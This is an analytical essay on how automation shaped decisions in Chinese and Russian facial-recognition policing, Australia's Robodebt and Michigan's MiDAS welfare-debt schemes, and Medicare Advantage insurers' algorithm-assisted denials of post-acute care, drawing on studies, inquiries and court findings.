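Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually increases unrest had less effect on it where police had already bought more facial recognition. They could not simply compare unrest before and after a purchase, because the buyers were places with recent unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and cameras reduced it by more than half, while cameras alone made no difference.

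The estimate for facial recognition alone is only marginally significant in the simplest analysis, but statistically stronger with controls for population. In average weather the reduction is small, roughly 0.15 events a quarter against an average of 2.4. Although the weather is effectively random, software purchases are not, so police forces that buy a lot may differ in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked some of these differences and found that neither past unrest nor police hiring explained the result. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security had no clear effect.

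This is good evidence that the software helps police to prevent unrest, but it does not show that governments changed their policy, because the study does not measure arrests or welfare. The software also seems to have saved labour, since police forces in the study hired fewer people in the year after buying it, and more of their recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, supports the finding with different data. It located cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras without facial recognition reduced protests within about 200 metres, and may have pushed some a little further away, but had no reliable effect on a city's total. Reverse causation cannot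 easily explain why cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, because unrest leads police to buy the software.

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, found that monitoring encourages ordinary citizens to follow rules, but that this effect weakens over time as they get used to being monitored and reassess the risk of disobeying.

Surveillance can also reduce crime, a benefit that a study of repression leaves out. In *Keeping an eye on the villain*, Hong Ma and colleagues (2026) found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks. To isolate the cameras' effect, they used the fact that cities with camera manufacturers tended to install more cameras. Some of the extra security spending that Xu counts as repression may therefore have paid for ordinary policing.

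Detection continues to get easier. Radio Free Asia reported in *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* that cameras from the Chinese company Dahua could alert the authorities when someone unfurled a banner. Human Rights in China reports in its *Digital Rights Report* (2026) that companies are now developing tools that profile individuals and predict their behaviour.

### Evidence from other countries

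Moscow police detained thousands of people at rallies in the winter of 2021, but largely left alone a rally for the opposition politician Alexei Navalny on 21 April. Over the next week they detained more than a hundred people, many at home. *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), a report by the Russian rights group OVD-Info, records 219 detentions after protests across Russia in 2018 and at least 454 in 2021, of which 363 followed the April rally. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, police began using facial recognition to detain people before they could protest, according to Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of US tech*.

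This looks like a policy switch from mass arrests at protests to selective arrests before or after them. But there is no comparison group, and the number of protests also changed. Russian courts seldom mention the technology, and OVD-Info found references to it in only six rulings on protest cases in 2021. OVD-Info relied mainly on what police told detainees and on how many little-known people the police managed to trace.

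Autocracies and weak democracies elsewhere were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance systems in years of unrest, according to *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. The purchases coincided with weakening democratic institutions but may not have caused it, since leaders who were already dismantling those institutions may also have bought the software. Pei argues in The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) that such imports improve a regime's surveillance but cannot reproduce China's, which also depends on the Party's organisation.

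In communist Poland, surveillance by human agents partly backfired. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) re-analyses research by Hager and Krakowski, who used secret police records from Upper Silesia. Municipalities with more agents had more group protests, though fewer individual acts of resistance such as refusing to work on Saturdays. Digital surveillance may provoke less anger because people notice it less, but that advantage could shrink if people learn what the surveillance is for. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports survey experiments with over 2,000 people in China, in which awareness of the state's repressive aims reduced support for surveillance.

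### Missing arrests, contracts and protests

Figures on the number and kind of people under surveillance in China are hard to find, as Pei told China Leadership Monitor, so he pieced together his own from local yearbooks. Xu counts detentions using names that human rights groups collect, which must miss many cases. Comparing each county with itself over time corrects for under-reporting at a constant rate, but not for changes in that rate. Xu's estimate is too low if cameras help police to make quieter arrests, and too high if human rights groups began to watch the pilot counties more closely.

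Published contracts are also incomplete. The main analysis in *AI-tocracy* leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which in Xinjiang account for almost 40% of public security purchases of facial recognition. It identifies contracts by supplier, so it may include a few for ordinary equipment, because some suppliers, such as Hikvision, also make hardware.

Unreported protests are a more serious problem, because if police who buy facial recognition also get better at keeping protests out of the news, the data will show a fall in unrest that did not happen. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors do not generally target reports of local unrest, and that their results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. The conference paper's count of protests is nearly 15 times as large as Beraja and colleagues' count of all unrest and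 shows a similar pattern, which makes gaps in news coverage a less likely explanation.

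## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients that they owed it money. The scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, automatically compared welfare records with tax records and treated a mismatch as proof of a debt unless the person could show otherwise.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, worked from officials' emails, briefings and Cabinet papers, whereas researchers studying Chinese police had to infer officials' decisions from budgets and contracts. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of the overview from the inquiry's final report.

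### How officers used to check for overpayments

The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and law. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fell once their earnings passed a set amount. Employers separately told the tax office how much they had paid each worker over the year.

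DHS had compared the two sets of figures for some years. For the three financial years from mid-2010 to mid-2013, the comparison identified 866,857 possible overpayments, or about 289,000 a year. Officers reviewed only about 20,000 files a year, roughly one in 14, and chose those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay records. DHS could raise a debt only after this process.

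The threshold model predicts that an office with limited staff will behave this way. A discrepancy can have an innocent cause, even though the unexamined files looked like uncollected money. For example, the tax office's figure could cover a whole year, whereas recipients declared only what they earned while on benefits. The commission also thought the 20,000 files already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money.

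### Turning a year's pay into a debt

Under Robodebt, DHS sent the recipient a letter with the employer's figure and told them to go online to explain why it differed from the income they had reported. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly across the fortnights it covered, a method called income averaging. For each fortnight in which the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software calculated an overpayment. DHS then demanded the total, and could add a 10% penalty.

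Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and draws a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. Suppose also that recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight freely and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. (These rates are invented to keep the sums simple.)

| Each fortnight | Working half (13 fortnights) | Benefit half (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
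| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she drew, correctly | A$0 | A$500 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | None claimed | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The software would assign her a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850. With the penalty, she would owe A$6,435, almost all of the A$6,500 she had properly received.

In general, if *b*(*y*) is the benefit due to someone who earns *y* in a fortnight, and *Y* is their pay for the year, averaging assigns a person who reported honestly a debt of

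Σ [*b*(*y*ₜ) − *b*(*Y*/26)],

summed over the fortnights *t* in which they drew benefits. The sum is zero for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. But people claim benefits when they are earning little, so their fortnights on benefit tend to be those in which they earned less than their yearly average. The errors therefore mostly go against the recipient.

More exact employment dates would have prevented some of the errors. If the woman's employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, the software would have divided her pay by 13 instead of 26 and found no debt. But employers did not have to report a period more exact than the financial year.

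The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from officers, who had previously needed evidence to raise a debt, to recipients, who now needed evidence to prevent one. Recipients might have to document their earnings from up to five years earlier, although DHS's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want an employer to learn that they had been on welfare. After studying how recipients behave, DHS staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

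Many people never saw a letter because DHS wrote to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. Others logged in and confirmed their employer's total, which was often right, without being warned that DHS would then average it. Recipients had 28 days after a debt notice to agree to a repayment plan before DHS began deducting money from their current benefits, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. DHS could also order the money to be taken from former recipients' tax refunds and bank accounts, and it issued the vast majority of these orders automatically.

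### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

Only about 40% of recipients made contact in DHS's 2015 pilot. The commission concluded that, at full scale, 60% of reviews would therefore end in probably inaccurate debts calculated by averaging income. DHS did not properly evaluate the pilot. In September 2016 it went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of reviews officers had done in a year.

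By 27 January 2017 the online system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people. They were 76% of those who had gone through it, a higher share than the pilot had implied. The system also sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

Robodebt covered far more cases than the old reviews had (a volume effect), and the added cases were the ones that officers had judged less promising (a scope effect). The commission did not know how many of the recovered debts were too small to justify the cost of recovering them.

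### How Cabinet came to approve it

The conservative coalition that won office in September 2013 had listed controlling the budget and reducing debt as its second priority. In June 2014 a Department of Human Services (DHS) minute set out the scheme's essential features without identifying the law as an obstacle, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The Department of Social Services asked its own lawyers for advice after DHS approached it in October. They replied that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income, so averaging income might not comply.

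On 12 February 2015 DHS sent its proposals to the two responsible ministers, with a note that DSS thought the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the document on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the scheme and work on the necessary legislation.

By 3 March, a draft for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that DHS would not change how it assessed income. The Cabinet committee that reviews spending approved the proposal on 25 March, with forecast gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 each. The reviews at first covered three financial years, and the government later added five more. According to AAP News, the government promised total savings of A$4.7 billion.

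The commission did not believe that anyone closely involved thought the legal problem had gone away. To make the scheme lawful, Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier, and the commission thought this would certainly have met opposition. Leaving averaging out of the Cabinet paper avoided both that opposition and the delay of changing the law. Officials removed these obstacles to carrying out the scheme by withholding information, and software played no part in removing them.

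### Who could have stopped it

Staff knew early that the debts were unreliable. In January 2017 an experienced Centrelink worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned DHS that computer matching would produce incorrect debts. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, dictated a response to the journalist less than 15 minutes after learning of the claim, but it did not address the incorrect debts. According to a summary of the worker's concerns, officers could not check the system's results against evidence that a person or employer had already supplied.

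Officers' objections had little effect because the process no longer needed officers to raise debts. Under the old system, an officer who doubted a debt could look for more evidence before raising it. Under Robodebt, the software raised the debt anyway, and an officer who doubted it had to persuade a manager or go to the press. Refusals by staff had become much less of an obstacle to raising debts, although nobody had dismissed the officers who might refuse.

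Outside checks also failed. DHS paused the online system in January 2017 after public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. DSS officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with the false explanation that DHS had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules reflected the law. The scheme resumed, and ministers cited the report against their critics for the next two years.

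Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member found averaging unlawful. DHS corrected the individual cases as the tribunal directed but kept averaging for everyone else. DHS never appealed the tribunal's decisions, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them. DHS could therefore lose the few cases that recipients appealed and still collect from the rest.

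In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave draft advice that averaging was not allowed, but nobody asked the firm to finalise it. A recipient named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, and DHS recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September 2019 he advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady wage. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. It then settled a second case, *Amato*, in which the court declared that averaged income could not prove a debt.

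### If every debt had needed an officer

At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, DHS would have needed 43 years to get through the 866,857 discrepancies in the first plan. The commission described minimal human involvement as critical to the predicted savings.

Staff costs alone might not have ruled out checking by hand. If an officer's day cost A$500, a two-day review would have cost A$1,000, less than the A$1,270 it was forecast to recover. But the forecast overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. Officers who obtained pay records would often have found a small debt or none, so careful reviews would have cost more and recovered less than planned.

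Officers could also raise debts without pay records, and some did. In 2015, before the online system opened, DHS ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax figures to raise a debt when the recipient did not respond. Services Australia, which replaced DHS, lists a manual programme among the scheme's earlier forms. Dividing a year's pay by 26 to get a fortnightly average takes seconds with a calculator. Collecting evidence was the expensive part of a review, and DHS avoided that expense by making recipients responsible for providing the evidence.

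The government would probably have used income averaging even if an officer had handled every debt, but against far fewer people. Requiring officers to obtain pay records first would have ended most of the averaging, because the false debts depended on nobody obtaining them.

### Did the policy come before the software?

There is a good case that the harm came from decisions by ministers and officials rather than from automation. The government wanted savings, and officials had chosen income averaging by early 2015, some 18 months before the online platform opened to everyone. People also misled Cabinet. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving a later settlement, has headings on "ministerial incompetence" and on the failure of ministers and officials to find out that the scheme was unlawful.

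The government's conduct after 2017 also points this way. The online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, and it became clear that the scheme would never deliver the promised savings. Much of the expense of carrying out the scheme had returned, yet the government continued for more than two years. That expense might have prevented the scheme in 2015, but it was not enough to end it once stopping meant admitting that the debts were wrong and refunding them.

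But DHS already had the tax data and wanted to recover overpayments, so prior intent does not explain why it turned to averaging on this scale when it did. According to LSJ, it had seldom used averaging until then, and usually with the recipient's agreement. In 2014 and 2015, ministers pressed harder for savings, and officials designed a process that needed hardly any staff. The savings forecast that went to Cabinet relied on that process, so the low cost officials expected from automation influenced the choice of policy before the software existed.

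The policy changed from investigating discrepancies to presuming that they were debts. The evidence cannot fully separate the effect of political pressure from the effect of cheaper processing, because both arrived together. A government with the same aims but no prospect of automation could have hired more reviewers or examined the next 20,000 files most likely to reveal debts, but it would have had much less reason to write to everyone with a discrepancy.

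The expected cost also turned out to be wrong. The commission estimated that the scheme cost A$971 million to set up, run, suspend and wind back, and saved A$406 million, a net loss of about A$565 million. Bill Shorten, a minister who had long opposed the scheme, read out the commission's figures in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. In the threshold model an organisation knows what each action costs, but DHS had counted the staff it would save and not the enquiries, errors and lawsuits that would follow, so the scheme looked cheaper to the people approving it than it was.

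### Refunds and compensation

In May 2020, the government promised to cancel every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose a claim in a class action. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Shorten put the number of people affected at 433,000 in The New Daily (2023), while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000.

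People owed some of the A$1.751 billion. Some recipients had under-reported their income, sometimes by accident because their pay periods did not match Centrelink's fortnights. Their debts might have been real but the amounts unreliable, and DHS's notices did not explain how it had calculated them.

The harm was not only financial. Some families received debt notices at Christmas, and some people first heard of a debt from a collector. The commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after DHS raised debts against them. These deaths may have led to reviews of individual cases, but neither department reviewed the scheme as a result.

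The first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, and about 45% of recipients got less than A$100, SBS News reported. The lawyers appealed in September 2024, using evidence the commission had uncovered. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement of A$475 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history. It gives about 125,000 registered claimants an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

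SBS puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it is money the government had no right to collect in the way it did. The commission's figure of A$565 million is a better measure of what the scheme wasted.

The government plans to pay the new compensation before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* in September so that the payments will not count as income for tax or benefits. The company that funded the class action has appealed over its own share, Caulfield (2026) reported in August in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

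### What happened to the officials

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its report. In March 2026, the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison.

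It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Some of their key admissions during the investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Those who ran the scheme have therefore been penalised mainly through public findings, while taxpayers have funded the refunds and compensation. In 2015, officials had little reason to expect a penalty, and the outcome 11 years later is consistent with that.

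### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The US state of Michigan ran a similar system for unemployment insurance, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and could find a claimant guilty of fraud without staff reading the file. It could spread earnings evenly across the weeks of a quarter, so a claimant who had truthfully reported a week without pay could appear to have lied. As in Australia, the claimant had to disprove the accusation. MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits.

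Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and concluded that 93% were wrong. The review does not show how many of these accusations staff would also have made, but few offices could have sustained that error rate if an officer had to find evidence for each case. Australia has no equivalent figure, because its government cancelled the averaged debts as a group without working out what each person had owed.

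## Denials of care by Medicare Advantage insurers

Welfare recipients in Australia and Michigan had to disprove debts that software had raised. Older Americans can face a similar burden when a private insurer refuses to pay for their care and they have to appeal.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Traditional Medicare pays hospitals and doctors for each service. More than half of members have instead chosen Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer covers their care and the government pays the insurer a fixed sum per member. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, covered 58% of Medicare Advantage members in 2023.

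### Why a fixed payment rewards denial

An insurer on a fixed payment keeps whatever it does not spend on care. It has to cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers, but it decides whether a particular patient needs a treatment. It therefore has a reason to refuse both useless treatment and treatment the patient needs. Hospitals and nursing facilities have the opposite incentive when Medicare pays them for each service. The insurers' trade group, AHIP, cites an official estimate that traditional Medicare paid $5.7 billion in 2013 for rehabilitation that was not reasonable and necessary (Snowbeck, 2026, *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*).

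Insurers mostly control spending through prior authorization, which requires a doctor or hospital to get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. Traditional Medicare seldom requires it and usually checks claims afterwards. In 1983 only 14% of American employers' health plans required prior authorization for hospital admissions. Prior authorization became practical on a large scale only with computers, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024.

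Medicare Advantage insurers refuse post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, far more often than other care. Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities offer more intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. Long-term hospitals treat critically ill patients for more than 25 days on average. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in an inpatient rehabilitation facility and $43,000 in a long-term hospital, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

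A patient who cannot go to a nursing facility may go home with visits from a nurse. In 2022 traditional Medicare paid about $1,900 for 30 days of these visits, around $12,700 less than the $14,650 it paid for a nursing facility stay. Some patients do just as well at home. Some studies have found that Medicare Advantage members use less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare and have equal or better outcomes.

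### Three insurers compared

The subcommittee's majority staff, who worked for Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, wrote *Refusal of Recovery*. They obtained 280,000 pages of internal documents from the three largest insurers, along with figures on post-acute care that the companies did not have to publish. The table shows the share of requests that each insurer initially denied.

| Insurer | Type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
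|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | Nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare | Rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare | Long-term hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 83.7% |
| CVS | Nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS | Rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS | Long-term hospital | 61.7% | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| Humana | Nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Humana | Rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 51.3% |
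| Humana | Long-term hospital | 57.3% | 39.9% | 61.4% |

### UnitedHealthcare: more denials as software arrived

UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of all requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Requests also increased, so the number of denials rose from about 26,000 to about 74,500 in two years. The company's denial rate for all kinds of care rose only slightly, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022.

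The company was automating its reviews over the same period. In early 2021 it tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve at once and those that staff had to examine. According to the minutes of a company committee, testing produced "faster handle times" and more denials, and the extra denials were due to evidence against the treatment that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model in May. Another tool cut six to ten minutes from each review by pointing reviewers to the relevant parts of a patient's file.

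If the minutes are right, some of the added denials were correct and the software helped staff find good reasons for them, but nobody outside the company checked the files. Clinicians still made the decisions in the test, but they denied more requests when they used the model.

The evidence linking this model to the rise in post-acute denials is weak. The documents describe a tool for medical procedures in general. If it had greatly increased denials of procedures, the company's overall denial rate should have risen, but it barely changed. The denial rate for nursing facilities had also already tripled between 2019 and 2020, before the committee saw the model.

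A better candidate is naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for insurers. UnitedHealthcare's parent company bought it in May 2020, and UnitedHealthcare began moving its post-acute reviews to naviHealth in 2021. In 2022, the first full year of this arrangement, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities was nine times its 2019 level. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long someone will need care. In 2019 it projected that one patient would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility, and according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day.

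The news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealthcare's performance goals for staff included following the algorithm's recommendations closely. A company presentation from January 2022 described care coordinators using nH Predict to choose where a patient should go after hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong and that the algorithm did not decide admissions.

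The causation could also run the other way, because a group that wanted to spend less on post-acute care had good reason to buy a company that specialises in managing it. Even so, the purchase gave UnitedHealthcare the staff, software and routine to question nursing stays that it had previously approved almost automatically.

### CVS: the price of approving too much

CVS denied about 24% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 26% in 2022, a small increase compared with UnitedHealthcare's. Over the same period, the number of requests it reviewed rose by 57.5%, while its enrolment grew by roughly 40%. Its denials rose from about 36,000 to 61,000, mostly because it reviewed more requests.

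At least some of the increase in post-acute care that CVS reviewed probably came from hospitals requesting more stays. The subcommittee suggests that CVS chose to review more of this care, but according to a footnote in its report, CVS had always required approval for every stay in a post-acute facility.

The evidence that CVS valued reviews for the denials they produced is stronger. In March 2022 it put aside a plan to reduce the number of reviews because the lost savings were "too large to move forward." In an October 2022 presentation, CVS estimated that automatically approving as many as 174,000 hospital and facility admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 per admission. In the same presentation, it valued 225,000 denials of such admissions at $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 per denial.

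If a review costs $76 and a denial saves $11,100, the insurer gains on average from reviewing any request with more than a 0.7% chance of denial. An eviction fee can be a large part of what a landlord hopes to collect, but reviewing a nursing stay costs very little compared with the stay itself. Cheaper reviews alone would therefore not have made many more denials worthwhile.

Software could still help CVS find the requests most worth examining. In 2019, CVS expected requests for procedures and other services from Medicare Advantage members to rise by 16% while its clinical review team shrank from 242 people to 220, leaving each reviewer with about 28% more requests to cover. Project Moses was meant to make this workload manageable by automatically approving safe requests, so that staff could concentrate on those with a "significant" chance of denial. CVS says it introduced the project in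 August 2020 and applied it to only a few groups of procedures.

CVS also tested a model that automatically approved admissions, using nearly half a million past requests from Medicare Advantage members. A setting that maximised savings would have left the company about $3.6 million better off, while one that maximised approvals would have lost the company more than $400,000. CVS counted an approval as a mistake if its staff thought they should have denied the request. These mistakes made up 1.5% of requests under the first setting and 2.1% under the second.

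Mistakes were about ten times as common for post-acute stays as for ordinary hospital stays. In a later presentation, CVS staff suggested automatically approving 12.2% of all Medicare Advantage admissions but only 2% of post-acute ones. The model could not deny care, but the setting CVS chose determined how many patients had to wait for a reviewer who could. CVS did not start using the model until May 2023, and then only for nursing facilities.

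In another case, the savings target came before the AI tool. In April 2021 a CVS vice-president emailed colleagues that she had to find $19.5 million of Medicare savings for the following year. One proposal was an AI system that monitored patients in nursing facilities to shorten or reduce their stays. CVS first expected it to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, and by November expected $77.3 million. It ended the programme in 2023.

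### Humana: training staff to deny

Humana's denial rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The documents do not show that software caused the increase, but they describe two training sessions in late 2021 on how to judge these requests. Those sessions had 128 and 125 reviewers, compared with seven at each of two sessions in 2020. In both 2021 sessions, the correct answer to the sample case was to deny the stay. Presenters stressed that these hospitals were a "high-cost intervention" and gave reviewers ways to explain a refusal to the patient's doctor.

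The training could not have caused all of the 54% rise, because the 2020 denial rate was unusually low. During the pandemic, Humana suspended prior authorization for some facilities in parts of the country, and its denial rate fell from 57.3% in 2019 to 39.9% in 2020. By 2022 it was 61.4%, 7% above the 2019 rate. Most of the rise was therefore a return to normal, and the training may explain some of the rest.

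The sessions show that the rules leave reviewers a lot of room for judgement. In June 2020, four of seven Humana reviewers would have denied a sample request and three would have approved it. An employer can influence these judgements by instructing reviewers, without software.

Some reviewing doctors also objected to Humana's letters suggesting hospice, which is care for the dying, as an alternative to a long-term hospital. After months of argument, Humana's medical reviewers made the wording optional in June 2022. This is a small example of the difficulty an organisation faces when its reviewers resist what it wants, though the resistance changed only the letters and denials continued.

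### Separating the tool from the incentive

All three companies received a fixed payment per member throughout these years, so the payment rule alone cannot explain why UnitedHealthcare's denial rate doubled while CVS's hardly changed. It may explain why UnitedHealthcare's rate rose rather than fell. In 2019 CVS was already denying nursing stays at 13 times UnitedHealthcare's rate, and in 2022 its rate was still much higher. UnitedHealthcare was moving closer to the rate of a rival that had acted on the same incentive earlier.

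Automation alone does not explain the differences between insurers' denial rates. CVS invested heavily in automation without a large rise in its denial rate, and Humana denied a larger share of requests for long-term hospital care without any automation that investigators could identify. Humana is an imperfect comparison, however, because it had used naviHealth for some post-acute care since 2017.

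CVS also used automation to help patients. Its 2022 projection was that software would approve 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for procedures and other services, compared with 11% of decisions about admissions and length of stay. It automated approval where a wrong approval would cost it little and kept human reviewers where a mistake would be expensive. This evidence suggests that financial incentives determined what each insurer aimed to do, and that software mainly changed how efficiently it could do it.

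UnitedHealthcare's record is the best evidence that there is also a scope effect. The insurer went from approving almost all nursing stays to refusing one in eight. That would be a scope effect if the newly refused patients had stronger claims than those it refused before, but showing this would require the patients' files.

### What had changed by 2024

The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) published two reports in June 2026. They cover requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers that together had 86% of Medicare Advantage members. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that these insurers denied 12% of requests for nursing facilities, with rates at individual insurers ranging from 0.4% to 23%.

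The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that these companies denied rehabilitation and long-term hospital stays more often than most of their peers. UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, Humana 54% and CVS 51%, while the other 16 insurers denied 41%. For long-term hospitals, CVS denied 80%, Humana 72%, UnitedHealthcare 71% and the rest 42%.

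In a letter to UnitedHealthcare dated 14 July 2026, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote that the problem had "if anything, intensified" since 2022 (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). That is doubtful for UnitedHealthcare. Its denial rate for nursing facilities was almost unchanged, at 12.9%, and its rates for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals had fallen from 71.4% and 83.7%. A federal rule that took effect in January 2024 may have contributed, since it required insurers to follow traditional Medicare's criteria for post-acute care. One month's figures are also weak evidence of a trend.

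The senators have a stronger case against Humana, whose denial rate for nursing facilities rose from 6.3% to 13.5%, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. The same letter gives Humana's denial rate for rehabilitation requests as 72%, but this appears to be Humana's rate for long-term hospitals.

According to the 2026 reports, naviHealth handled half of all nursing facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did their own reviews and 9% for other contractors. The three-point gap between naviHealth and those insurers is far smaller than UnitedHealthcare's rise from 1.4% to 12.6%, and it could arise because insurers that want more denials hire naviHealth. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reported that naviHealth denied 68%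 of rehabilitation requests, again more than insurers or other contractors did.

For-profit plans denied 13% of nursing facility requests, while non-profit plans denied 8%, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, an article by LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers. Both kinds of plan receive fixed payments, but only for-profit plans have shareholders who expect a return. HHS OIG took the difference as a sign that financial incentives may partly drive denials.

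### Why wrongful denials cost insurers little

Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the nursing facility denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of those appealed to it. Overall, insurers reversed about 17 of every 100 denials and let the rest stand.

Let *S* be what the insurer saves when a denial stands, *a* the share of denials that patients appeal, and *o* the share of appeals that succeed. Leaving aside the cost of handling appeals, the insurer's average saving per denial is

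*S*(1 − *ao*).

With the $12,700 difference between a nursing stay and home care, the insurer gains about $10,500 on average from each denial. If every patient appealed and won as often as those who appeal now, the gain would be about $600. An insurer that loses an appeal pays for the stay it should have covered, so apart from the paperwork it is no worse off than if it had approved the request. At current appeal rates, a regulator would have to fine the insurer about $62,000 for each reversed denial to cancel the gain.

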